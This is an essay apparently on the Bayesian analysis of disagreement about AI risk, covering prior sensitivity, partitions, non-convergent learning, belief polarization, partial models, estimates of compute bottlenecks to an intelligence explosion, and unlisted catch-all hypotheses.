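*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) warns that the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior, depends heavily on that prior even when the data are strong. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) says that Bayes factors are more sensitive to priors than estimates within a single model are.

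*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) gives the example of a researcher who estimates a quantity of ordinary size from informative data, using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. Raising the standard deviation to 1,000 barely changes the estimate, but it cuts the model's average likelihood about tenfold. The wider prior spreads the same weight over ten times the range, so about a tenth as much falls on the values that fit the data. Two researchers using these different priors could nearly agree on the estimate and still disagree about tenfold on how well the evidence supports the model.

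Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence on the prior is a defect. Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, say it is, because the Bayes factor can depend strongly on details of the prior that hardly affect any other conclusion. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* defends the dependence for psychological models, on the grounds that their quantities stand for things psychologists have theories about, so a prior over those quantities is part of the theory. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, likewise hold that different priors "encode different hypotheses" and so should give different answers.

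The defence fits Ann and Bob better than the complaint does. Their weights express views about how AI causes harm, so they are in effect using "dangerous" to name two different hypotheses. The complaint would apply to someone who had never thought about the weights before picking them.

Bartoš and colleagues recommend varying the prior to check how far a conclusion depends on it. For Ann and Bob, let w be the weight on "own goals" within "dangerous", and also the weight on "little effect" within "safe". Ann's w is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is (0.2 + 0.6w)/(0.4 − 0.3w), which passes 1 when w is about 0.22. The misbehaviour should alarm anyone whose w is above that figure and mildly reassure anyone whose w is below it.

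Evidence can also bear on the weights themselves. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* compares a sceptic's hypothesis with three versions of a proponent's, which differ only in their priors. The sceptic's hypothesis predicts the data about 5 times as well as the conservative version and 26 times as well as the optimistic one, so the conservative version predicts the data about 5 times as well as the optimistic one. By the same method, the first misbehaviour favours Ann's version of "dangerous" over Bob's by 0.74 to 0.26, and Bob's version of "safe" over Ann's by 0.37 to 0.13, a ratio of about 2.8 in both cases.

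### Redrawing the partition

Ann and Bob's disagreement looks different when the question changes. Suppose the question is whether AI agents will become powerful in their own right. "Own goals" and "controllable" count as yes, while "misuse" and "little effect" count as no. Both people again start at 50%, but this time both move towards yes, Ann to 87% and Bob to 70%.

| Comparison | Ann's prior odds | Bob's prior odds | Ann's likelihood ratio | Bob's likelihood ratio |
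|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous against safe | 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Powerful agents against the rest | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| "Own goals" against "controllable" | 9 | 1/9 | 2 | 2 |

Ann, Bob and the test are the same in every row. In the first row, Ann and Bob have the same prior and opposite likelihood ratios. In the last, they have the same likelihood ratio and differ only in their priors. Whether two people differ in their priors or in their likelihoods therefore depends on the partition used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about scientific tests, that no statement is by nature a hypothesis or a background assumption, because these are roles a statement plays in a particular inquiry.

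Some partitions are more useful than others for settling an argument. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argues that people don't need to agree exactly on likelihoods if their likelihood ratios favor the same hypothesis for every possible result. Geologists could not say exactly how probable the matching coastlines of Africa and South America would be if the continents had drifted apart, but they could agree that the match was much more probable than if the continents had never moved. Ann and Bob don't meet Hawthorne's condition when they compare "dangerous" with "safe", but they do meet it in the other two comparisons, so they would do better to discuss those two.

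### The deflationary thesis

If a finer partition can turn Ann and Bob's disagreement about likelihoods into one about priors, perhaps it can do the same for any disagreement. According to the deflationary thesis, it can, and a difference between models is only a difference between priors on a larger space.

To build that space, let a state be whatever is true about AI, and let an interpretation be a complete rule for how probable each piece of evidence is in each state. Every cell of the larger space is a pair made up of a state s and an interpretation m. Each person's likelihood for a state is then an average over interpretations:

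P(E|s) = Σ P(E|s, m) × P(m|s)

The first factor in each term of the sum is the same for everyone, because the interpretation fixes it by definition, so people can differ only in the second factor, which is a prior.

Suppose Ann and Bob had disagreed about the likelihood of misbehaviour under a specific story, "capable but controllable". Ann puts it at 0.1 because she thinks agents behave in tests much as they do in ordinary use. Bob puts it at 0.4 because he thinks testers provoke misbehaviour. Splitting the story into "controllable, with realistic tests" and "controllable, with provocative tests" lets both accept 0.1 for the first version and 0.4 for the second. They then differ only in how probable they find each version. A defender of the thesis can repeat this for any disagreement that remains.

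Specialists also handle such cases this way. When rival hypotheses rely on different background assumptions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends joining each hypothesis to its assumptions and testing the combinations. The people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model were unsure how their observations related to the facts, but in Danenberg's terms they become ordinary learners once the state has two dimensions. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn that includes worldviews as background beliefs in a network of connected beliefs. The people in it agree on how the beliefs depend on one another and on how reliable the evidence is, yet differences in their priors are enough to make their views diverge.

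Norton explains why priors seem to account for the whole disagreement. A full prior fixes what a person would believe after learning anything, which makes it "an exhaustive catalog" of their future opinions. On this account, "AI as normal technology" and "intelligence explosion" are two regions of one hypothesis space, and the dispute is about how much probability each deserves. People who weight the regions differently should then be expected to react in opposite ways to the same news, even though such reactions seemed to count against the priors explanation.

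### What the thesis leaves out

For any two people with coherent probabilities, an observer can write down a larger space on which they differ only in their priors, but the two people may not accept that space. Ann can agree that misbehaviour has a likelihood of 0.4 under Bob's interpretation, but that gives her no reason to think the interpretation might be right. If she gives it a probability of zero, no amount of shared evidence will close the gap between her and Bob. The split into realistic and provocative tests worked because Ann and Bob both understood the two possibilities and took them seriously.

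Rival models do not always fit together easily. Yao and Gelman describe the same move to a higher level, where a statistician assigns probabilities to whole models, and note that the models may share no useful set of quantities. Norton adds that Bayes' rule cannot be used to assess a hypothesis that is missing from the space. In 1905, for example, Einstein proposed that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's frame of reference, and long afterwards many critics still refused to take the idea seriously. Norton expects Bayesians to reply that a logic of evidence cannot also be responsible for inventing new possibilities. That is fair, but it means that people have to agree on a space before they can compare their priors on it. If the AI dispute is partly about which space to use, the deflationary thesis describes only the disagreement that remains after people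 have agreed on one.

Calling everything a prior also makes the word less useful, because it then covers disagreements that call for different evidence. If a mediator told Ann and Bob that they had different priors, they could object that they both started at 50%. The mediator would have to explain that Ann and Bob gave the four stories different weights. They would then know to look for evidence about whether harm from AI tends to come from agents acting on their own or from people misusing them. If they disagreed about whether tests are realistic, they would need to compare how agents behave in tests and in ordinary use. And if they agreed on every likelihood for "dangerous" and "safe", any informative evidence would do, provided there was enough of it.

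Norton has a similar worry about Bayesian accounts of science, which can seem to justify almost any rule of reasoning once someone adds suitable assumptions. If a defender of the deflationary thesis may add new cells after seeing how people react, no reaction could count against it. The thesis is more informative when the cells are fixed in advance. With the four stories, a single misbehaviour has to double both people's odds on "own goals" against "controllable". If Bob reported that his odds on that pair had not moved, he would not have been reasoning with those four stories.

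## How different models make the same evidence mean different things

Ann and Bob both ended up convinced that AI is dangerous because each of their four stories predicted a different rate of misbehaviour, so with enough tests they could learn the rate and identify the right story. But if safe AI and dangerous AI could both produce the same rate, two people can learn that rate exactly and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

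### A high rate of alarming tests

Suppose Carol and Dan each think there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous. Researchers then run thousands of tests on AI agents, and the agents do something alarming in a large share of them. Carol and Dan both accept these results. Before the tests, Carol thought there was a 90% chance of seeing a rate that high if AI is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. Dan also put the chance at 90% if AI is dangerous, but at 60% if it is safe, because testers design their tests to provoke alarming behaviour.

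| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high rate if AI is dangerous | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a high rate if AI is safe | 5% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a high rate | 18 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "dangerous" after a high rate | 95% | 60% |
| Probability of "dangerous" after a low rate | 10% | 20% |

With equal priors, Carol's new probability is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), and Dan's is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60).

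More tests of the same kind will change neither number, because Carol and Dan already know the rate. Given that rate, another alarming result is exactly as probable if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, so each further result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The deflationary thesis is right that the two differ in their priors over four combinations of danger and rate, but no number of such tests can remove the effect of those priors. To move closer to agreement, Carol and Dan would need another kind of evidence, such as how often agents misbehave when nobody is trying to provoke them.

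Carol may suspect Dan of explaining away a result he dislikes, and she can check this against the table. A low rate would have lowered Dan's estimate to 20%, so he can still learn from the tests despite his opinion of them. That opinion also committed him in advance to giving a high rate a 75% chance, compared with Carol's 47.5%. If he came up with the 60% only after seeing the results, her suspicion would be fair.

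### How small doubts become large disagreements

Acemoglu and colleagues study the general version of this problem. Two people watch the same endless sequence of signals, such as test results. In the standard theory, each person knows how often an alarming result occurs if AI is dangerous and how often it occurs if AI is safe. In their version, each person is unsure of both frequencies and spreads some probability over every possible value. After enough tests, both people know the actual frequency, ρ, and each person's odds settle at

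long-run odds = prior odds × f(ρ if dangerous)/f(ρ if safe)

Here f is the probability density the person gave to that frequency before seeing any results. Carol's 18 and Dan's 1.5 are simple versions of the ratio on the right. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, because once people know the frequency, further tests give them no more evidence.

Carol and Dan will make the same forecasts about future tests. If 70% of past tests were alarming, they will both give the next one a 70% chance of being alarming, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. But they will agree about danger only if their priors and density ratios happen to balance. Their forecasting records could therefore stay identical, however many tests they see, without providing any evidence about which of them is right about danger.

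Acemoglu and colleagues show that even small doubts about the tests can lead to large disagreements. As a person's doubts shrink towards zero, the person becomes nearly certain of eventually learning the truth. But for every version of the standard theory, there is a way to add doubts, as small as one likes, that leaves both people nearly certain their beliefs will end up far apart. To expect agreement, each person must also be confident that the other will learn the truth, and small doubts can destroy that confidence much more easily than a person's confidence in their own learning.

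For example, suppose Carol starts with a probability of one third that AI is dangerous, and Dan starts with two thirds. Carol is almost sure that the rate of alarming test results will be between 74% and 76% if AI is dangerous, and between 24% and 26% if it is safe. Dan is almost sure that it will be between 79% and 81% if AI is dangerous, and between 19% and 21% if it is safe. Each leaves a tiny probability that the tests are uninformative and the rate could be anything. If the rate is 75%, Carol becomes nearly certain that AI is dangerous, while Dan concludes that the tests are uninformative and stays at two thirds. If it is 80%, Dan becomes nearly certain and Carol stays at one third. Whatever the rate, their final probabilities differ by about a third or more, and both can predict this before seeing the results.

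Dan's reaction may be reasonable even though 75% is much closer to 80% than to 20%, because a result that is too strong can be a reason to doubt the measurement. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive traces at three sites would seem to be strong evidence of one, but traces at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were responding to something else. Their theorem shows only that some small doubts prevent agreement. Two people who have exactly the same doubts will still agree.

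### Why the tails matter

How much probability a person gives to being badly wrong determines which doubts matter. Suppose Carol and Dan have equal priors again. Carol expects 60% of tests to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is safe. Dan expects 90% and 10%. The actual rate is 60%, which is 30 points below what Dan expected from dangerous AI and 50 points above what he expected from safe AI.

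If Dan thinks his errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, he will consider an error of 30 points about 80 trillion times as probable as one of 50, and he will be as convinced as Carol that AI is dangerous. If he instead thinks the probability of a large error falls only with the square of its size, an error of 30 points is (50/30)², or about 2.8, times as probable as one of 50, and he will put the probability that AI is dangerous at only 74%. Being surer of his figures wouldn't raise that probability. If he assumed his errors were typically half as large, the chances of a 30-point error and a 50-point error would fall by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same.

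Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agreement survives small doubts about how to interpret the evidence when the distributions have thin tails, like the normal and exponential, but not when they have fat tails, like the Pareto and t. Fat tails are natural for people who are unsure how wrong they might be, since a normal distribution whose spread is uncertain becomes a t distribution. Nobody has a long record of comparing AI test results with later catastrophes, so fat tails seem to better describe the uncertainty of anyone thinking carefully about AI risk.

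This need not produce a large disagreement. Suppose Carol had expected a rate of 75% from dangerous AI and 25% from safe AI, while Dan had expected 80% and 20%. An observed rate of 75% would then make Dan about 99% confident that the AI is dangerous, even with the same fat tails. The gap stays wide only if people expected quite different test results to begin with.

This kind of disagreement can also seem to be ending when it isn't. From a handful of results, Carol and Dan could tell that most tests are alarming but not whether the rate is 75% or 80%, so they would read the results in much the same way and move closer together. As results accumulate, finer differences start to matter, and their views can separate again. In one calculation by Acemoglu and colleagues, two people start 33 percentage points apart, and the expected gap shrinks at first but eventually approaches 56 points. Even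 when the two know the frequencies to three decimal places, the gap starts growing rapidly after about 30 signals. So people whose views on AI have been converging for a while can't yet conclude that they interpret the evidence in the same way.

### When reasonable people move in opposite directions

In the first example, the high rate of alarming tests worried both Carol and Dan, though Dan less. Whether people can reasonably move in opposite directions depends on how the evidence is connected to the hypothesis. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) maps these connections with Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it. The two people in its analysis agree on the diagram and on every conditional probability in it, and may differ only in their priors for the variables with no incoming arrows.

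The two people can move in opposite directions only if some path from those variables to the evidence bypasses the hypothesis. For example, a patient's blood sugar might affect a cholesterol test, so the same result could lead two doctors who disagree about the blood sugar to opposite conclusions about which disease the patient has. In Dan's case, the path that bypasses the hypothesis runs from the design of a test to its result.

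The same rule applies when two people's views move closer together, one person becoming more confident and the other less. Jern and colleagues show that every network that allows this also allows people to move apart. So if it is reasonable for a sceptic and a worried expert to move closer together after reading the same report, they might also reasonably move further apart.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and each group became more confident in its original view. Psychologists usually treat this as bias. But suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does not. Suppose also that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the expert consensus is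 correct, but only a 50% chance if the consensus is wrong.

Conflicting studies are then more probable if the experts are wrong (a 25% chance for a given pair of results) than if they are right (9%). The supporter thinks that if the experts are wrong, the death penalty probably works, so the mixed evidence raises the supporter's confidence that it works from 80% to about 88%. The same evidence lowers the confidence of an opponent with the opposite views from 20% to about 12%.

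A 1991 study by Plous is closer to the AI dispute. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Afterward, supporters were more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have held a worldview in which breakdowns are inevitable and good safety systems contain them, while the opponents held one in which any breakdown is a sign of danger. People could disagree in the same way about an AI company that stops a misbehaving agent before it does harm.

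These explanations show only that the participants could have been reasoning well. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, people moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of cases even when the network allowed it. Such explanations also can't cover every case. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people's beliefs often change in predictable ways, which standard Bayesian reasoning forbids. Carol's expectations follow this rule, because she gave herself a 47.5% chance of ending at 95% and a 52.5% chance of ending at 10%, which averages to the 50% she started with. If someone can tell in advance that next year's AI news will strengthen their present opinion, whatever the news is, having a different model of the evidence doesn't justify the change.

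### Models that leave out a variable

Carol and Dan consider the same variables but disagree about how those variables are related. People can also disagree about which variables to consider. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) define a person's model as the set of variables the person treats as relevant to some event. The person knows how often the event really occurs for each combination of values of those variables, and uses any other information only to infer those values.

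In the first example, an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50% chance. Someone who considers both conditions gives the event a probability of 1/4. Someone who models only the first condition gives the event no chance if that condition fails and a 1/2 chance if it holds, so their overall probability is also 1/4.

Both people then learn whether the second condition holds. The full reasoner moves to 1/2 if it holds and to 0 if it fails. The other person considers only whether the news is relevant to the first condition, concludes that it isn't, and stays at 1/4 either way, even though the outcome is impossible if the second condition fails.

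Suppose AI will transform the economy within ten years only if it becomes capable enough to do most work and organisations are willing to deploy it widely.

| What people learn | Models only capability | Models only deployment | Models both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AI will be capable enough | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| AI will not be capable enough | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Organisations will deploy it widely | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
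| Organisations will not deploy it widely | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both conditions hold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three people start with the same probability, and none of them has a fact wrong. The person who models capability will be baffled when a breakthrough leaves the person who models deployment at 1/4. The person who models deployment will be just as baffled when the capability modeller ignores a survey showing that hardly any organisations want the technology.

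In the last row, the two people with partial models both give the event a probability of 1/2, although it is certain. Averaging their estimates still gives 1/2. Mailath and Samuelson prove that this can happen quite generally when people's models don't overlap, even if together the models include every relevant variable. In some situations, the probability that their combined information supports is higher than every individual estimate or lower than every individual estimate.

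The person who models deployment keeps the same estimate because capability and deployment are independent in this example. Suppose instead that the two match three times out of four, because organisations are more willing to deploy AI that works. The starting probability of the event is then 3/8. On learning that AI will be capable enough, someone who models both moves to 3/4. Someone who models only deployment takes the news as evidence that deployment is more likely and moves to 9/16. A partial model can therefore make a person underreact to news without ignoring it.

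Both camps in the AI dispute take a broader view than the people in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor's causal chain starts with capability, and *AI 2027* describes in detail how an AI company uses its own systems. The example fits the dispute better for variables that only one side uses. Evidence about the returns to AI research should barely change the views of someone who holds the normal technology model, unless it also bears on how fast organisations change. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say self-improvement isn't a crux for them.

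Talking may not resolve disagreement between people with different models. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis extended Aumann's coin example to show that people with a common prior who keep announcing their updated probabilities will agree after a limited number of rounds, as Liang describes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Mailath and Samuelson applied the same procedure to people with different models. Each person's probability settles, but the probabilities can settle at different values.

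People with different models can interpret the same evidence differently whether or not they know each other's models. An investor who studies company accounts may not understand how someone who studies price charts reaches a conclusion, but accept that the method might make sense. Mailath and Samuelson call this "unknown sense". The same investor may understand exactly how an astrologer reaches a prediction and still think the method not worth adopting. Mailath and Samuelson call this "known nonsense". The investor can still learn from the astrologer if government officials follow horoscopes, because the horoscopes then carry information about policy.

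### Why not just assume different priors?

Mailath and Samuelson explain lasting disagreement by giving people different models. Giving them different priors would have been simpler, but they avoided this because allowing any priors at all places very few limits on what people might come to believe. People with different models can still share a prior over the variables their models have in common. An observer who knows which variables each person considers can then use the theory to predict how each will react to a given piece of news.

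This partly answers the worry that the deflationary thesis can accommodate any reaction. Someone who models only deployment must stay at 1/4 after independent news about capability, and must move as far as the full reasoner after news about deployment. If that person ignored both kinds of news, or reacted strongly to both, the proposed model would be wrong. A claim that the two AI camps have different models should be able to pass the same kind of test, so anyone who makes it should specify which news will move one camp but not the other.

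People with different models can still reach similar conclusions. Mailath and Samuelson show that their conclusions will, with high probability, be close if their models give sufficiently similar estimates across the possible situations. Two people could meet this condition without sharing any variables, if one person's variables nearly always rise and fall with the other's. People will also reach similar conclusions if their models share enough of the variables that matter. They may each hold some bizarre additional beliefs and have very little information, but they need a broadly similar understanding of what the information means.

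Mailath and Samuelson's theory is open to the obvious objection that the people in it never question their models. Mailath and Samuelson admit that this is dogmatic, but assume it so that they can study how people learn from one another. In defence, they argue that the list of variables someone might consider is endless and data are always finite, so many different models will fit any set of observations. A person can also blame a surprising result on some factor outside the model. They cite a study of 75 professional forecasters who predicted American inflation between 2007 and 2014. The forecasters mostly updated like good Bayesians, but they seemed to use different models and to stick with them, although less so in years of crisis.

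The objection still has force for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong, which a truly dogmatic reasoner could not do. But willingness to doubt one's model doesn't guarantee agreement. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, people are uncertain how to interpret the signals, and when that uncertainty has fat tails, it keeps them from agreeing.

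### A real case: can computing power stop an intelligence explosion?

Researchers who study the intelligence explosion have run into this problem with real data. AI research needs people or AI systems to do the thinking and computing power, or compute, to run experiments. If AI supplied a huge amount of thinking while the stock of computers stayed fixed, research might keep accelerating or stall for lack of experiments.

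The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimizing company will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by about σ%. When σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing compute, perhaps through better-designed experiments. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research output, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

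*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a software-driven explosion, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, λ (the gain from adding research labour) must exceed β (how fast new ideas get harder to find), as in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

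Earlier arguments had to borrow a value for σ from other research. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI using an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories. Whitfill and Wu instead collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period, and Whitfill and Wu asked how far the companies had responded by using more compute per employee.

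They fitted two specifications to the same 27 observations. In the first, researchers need compute, and σ is 2.58, so the two inputs are easy to substitute, which supports an explosion. In the second, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Here σ is −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so this result supports a bottleneck.

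| Observations or method | σ if research needs compute | σ if research needs frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is right for frontier experiments, but in the last row the compute estimate drops below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, which is too little to show that compute is a bottleneck, but the drop does mean that the case for easy substitution depends partly on how one prices computer chips.

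The figures for frontier experiments have a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption means a company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. They warn that if the true ratio changed a lot, this estimate "could be badly wrong".

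The compute specification has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, and doing so changes the estimate enormously. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which specification is right. More observations of the same kind might not settle the question, because nearly everything in the industry grew at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about estimates of the returns to AI research. Those estimates come from a period of rapid growth in compute, so the gains attributed to better software may have depended on more hardware.

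A later estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), changes the variables again. It divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because tasks that only humans can do limit progress if AI gains no new capabilities, and a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

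Those simulations all use an elasticity between 0 and 0.83, with a central value of 0.61. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, any value below 1 makes an explosion implausible. In Tadepalli's model, such values still allow an explosion about half the time, because AI keeps taking over tasks that used to hold research back. The two elasticities describe different things. Tadepalli's describes how well one research task can substitute for another, and the compute in this model runs AI researchers. The model leaves out the compute those researchers would need for experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu set out to measure. Anyone citing an elasticity of 0.6 as evidence against an explosion would therefore need to say which model it came from.

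Other variables may be missing from both. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Trammell calls this a missing parameter in models of the intelligence explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) judges Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and notes that nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs get larger. Their two specifications differ on this question, which AI companies could investigate directly. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would save money. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice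 as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

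## Hypotheses that one side lacks or cannot state

An experiment on labour and compute could help researchers choose between two accounts of AI research, because they have already written both accounts down. In many arguments about AI risk, nobody has written down both hypotheses. One person may never have thought of the other's hypothesis, or may think the words expressing it are meaningless.

### Unlikely, missing or meaningless

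Suppose Erin, Femi and Grace are each told that AI will cause an intelligence explosion. Erin understands the claim and gives it a probability of 0.1%. Femi had never considered it. Grace has often heard it but thinks it is meaningless, because in her view intelligence isn't a quantity that could explode. None of them was preparing for an explosion, and a survey that asked only for a probability might record a number close to zero for all three.

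| | Erin | Femi | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the hypothesis | Improbable | Missing | Meaningless |
| Can say what to expect if it is true | Yes | Not until someone describes it | No |
| What new evidence does | Changes its probability | Changes only the probabilities of other hypotheses | Changes only the probabilities of other hypotheses |
| What would help | Evidence | A description | A definition |

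Evidence can change Erin's mind quickly. Two independent findings, each 100 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, would raise her probability from 0.1% to about 91%.

The same findings can't do this for Femi or Grace. Conditioning, the ordinary Bayesian way to learn, sets the new probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E at P(H and E)/P(E). Femi has no value for P(H and E) because H isn't in his hypothesis space, which is called unawareness. If an explosion began, he would attribute it to whichever of his existing hypotheses fitted best. Grace knows the words for H but can't say what she would observe if H were true, so she has no likelihood to use in the formula. Someone who understands H but gives it a probability of exactly zero also can't raise that probability by conditioning, because P(H and E) can't be larger than P(H).

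It can be hard to tell from someone's silence which of these states they are in. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest who hears singing from the shower in a shared flat and wonders whether it is the landlord or the tenant, Bob. If the singer turned out to be another tenant, a first-time visitor would be mildly surprised and an old friend of the household would be astonished, although neither had thought of that possibility. Mahtani concludes that people can have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Silence can also mean that someone considered a possibility and set it aside, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they left self-improvement largely out of their essay.

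### When evidence forces a change of model

Sometimes an observation is so strange that a person has to look for a new hypothesis. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study people who are unsure how one thing causes another and who may be ignoring a variable. In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt the snakes and the cobra population to fall. Instead people breed cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the cobra population rises. The governor's model gave this result a probability of zero, so he can't explain it by adjusting his probabilities and has to adopt a different model.

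Halpern and colleagues represent this by giving each person a set of fallback beliefs, one for every observation that their current beliefs rule out. The person needn't be conscious of these beliefs, which are only an outsider's description of how the person would react. The theory can therefore predict when the governor will abandon his model, but it doesn't explain how he comes to think of snake breeding.

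A wrong model can also last forever. In another example, a tribe prays before every dawn, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises each day, as their model predicts. Skipping one prayer would expose the error, but they believe that would be too dangerous to try. AI safety could run into a similar problem. If companies take strict precautions and no catastrophe follows, some people could conclude that the precautions worked and others that they were never needed, and the result would fit both beliefs.

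A third example is closer to the AI dispute because it involves chance. Someone repeatedly chooses between two actions, left and right, and considers only two theories. Either right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, or the reverse. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. After choosing right for a while, the person sees it succeed half the time, concludes that left is better, and switches. Left also succeeds half the time, so they switch back, and this goes on forever. Neither theory gives any single result a probability of zero, so nothing forces the person to give up both.

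Few claims about AI risk rule any event out completely, so both camps can usually treat a surprising event as improbable but possible. They may therefore never have the governor's reason to start again. As a precaution, they could set aside some probability in advance for meeting evidence they can't explain. Halpern and colleagues describe people who do this without being able to say what the evidence would be.

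### The catch-all

In a discussion published in 1962, statisticians argued about how to leave room for hypotheses that nobody has listed. *G.A. Barnard*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, reproduces the exchange. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if a person has counted every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be vague, but thought the probability of the catch-all itself would usually be very small.

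Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Nobody could answer, because a hypothesis has to be definite before it can give a probability to anything. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called this a red herring. He said that a posterior probability holds only if the truth is among the listed hypotheses, and that if someone thinks of a brilliant new one, Bayesians will add it to the list. Until then, it shares a small reserve of probability, ε, with the other unlisted hypotheses. Barnard replied that the letter ε makes the reserve seem small, though it could be anything up to one.

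Barnard's deeper complaint was that two such conditional probabilities may not be comparable. If two people each give a hypothesis a probability of one third after considering different lists of alternatives, they haven't necessarily reached the same conclusion. Lindley answered that a third is a third, and that he would bet on it at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this would make sense only if Lindley knew that the condition was true. Similarly, two people who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% could have reached different conclusions if one had never thought about misuse and the other had never thought about runaway goals.

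### Comparing only the theories on the table

The philosopher Wesley Salmon agreed that the likelihood of the catch-all is intractable. The catch-all includes every theory that nobody has thought of yet, so working out how well it predicts the evidence would mean guessing the future history of science. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), therefore proposed comparing only specific theories. The catch-all enters Bayes' rule through P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is the same for every theory. Dividing one theory's posterior by another's cancels it out:

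P(T1|E)/P(T2|E) = P(T1)/P(T2) × P(E|T1)/P(E|T2)

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 45% to the intelligence explosion model, 45% to the normal technology model, and 10% to "something else". They then see evidence with a likelihood of 0.2 under the explosion model and 0.1 under the normal technology model. Nobody knows its likelihood under "something else", so the table uses three possible values.

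| Likelihood under "something else" | Intelligence explosion | Normal technology | Something else | Explosion ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 2 |
| 1 | 38% | 19% | 43% | 2 |

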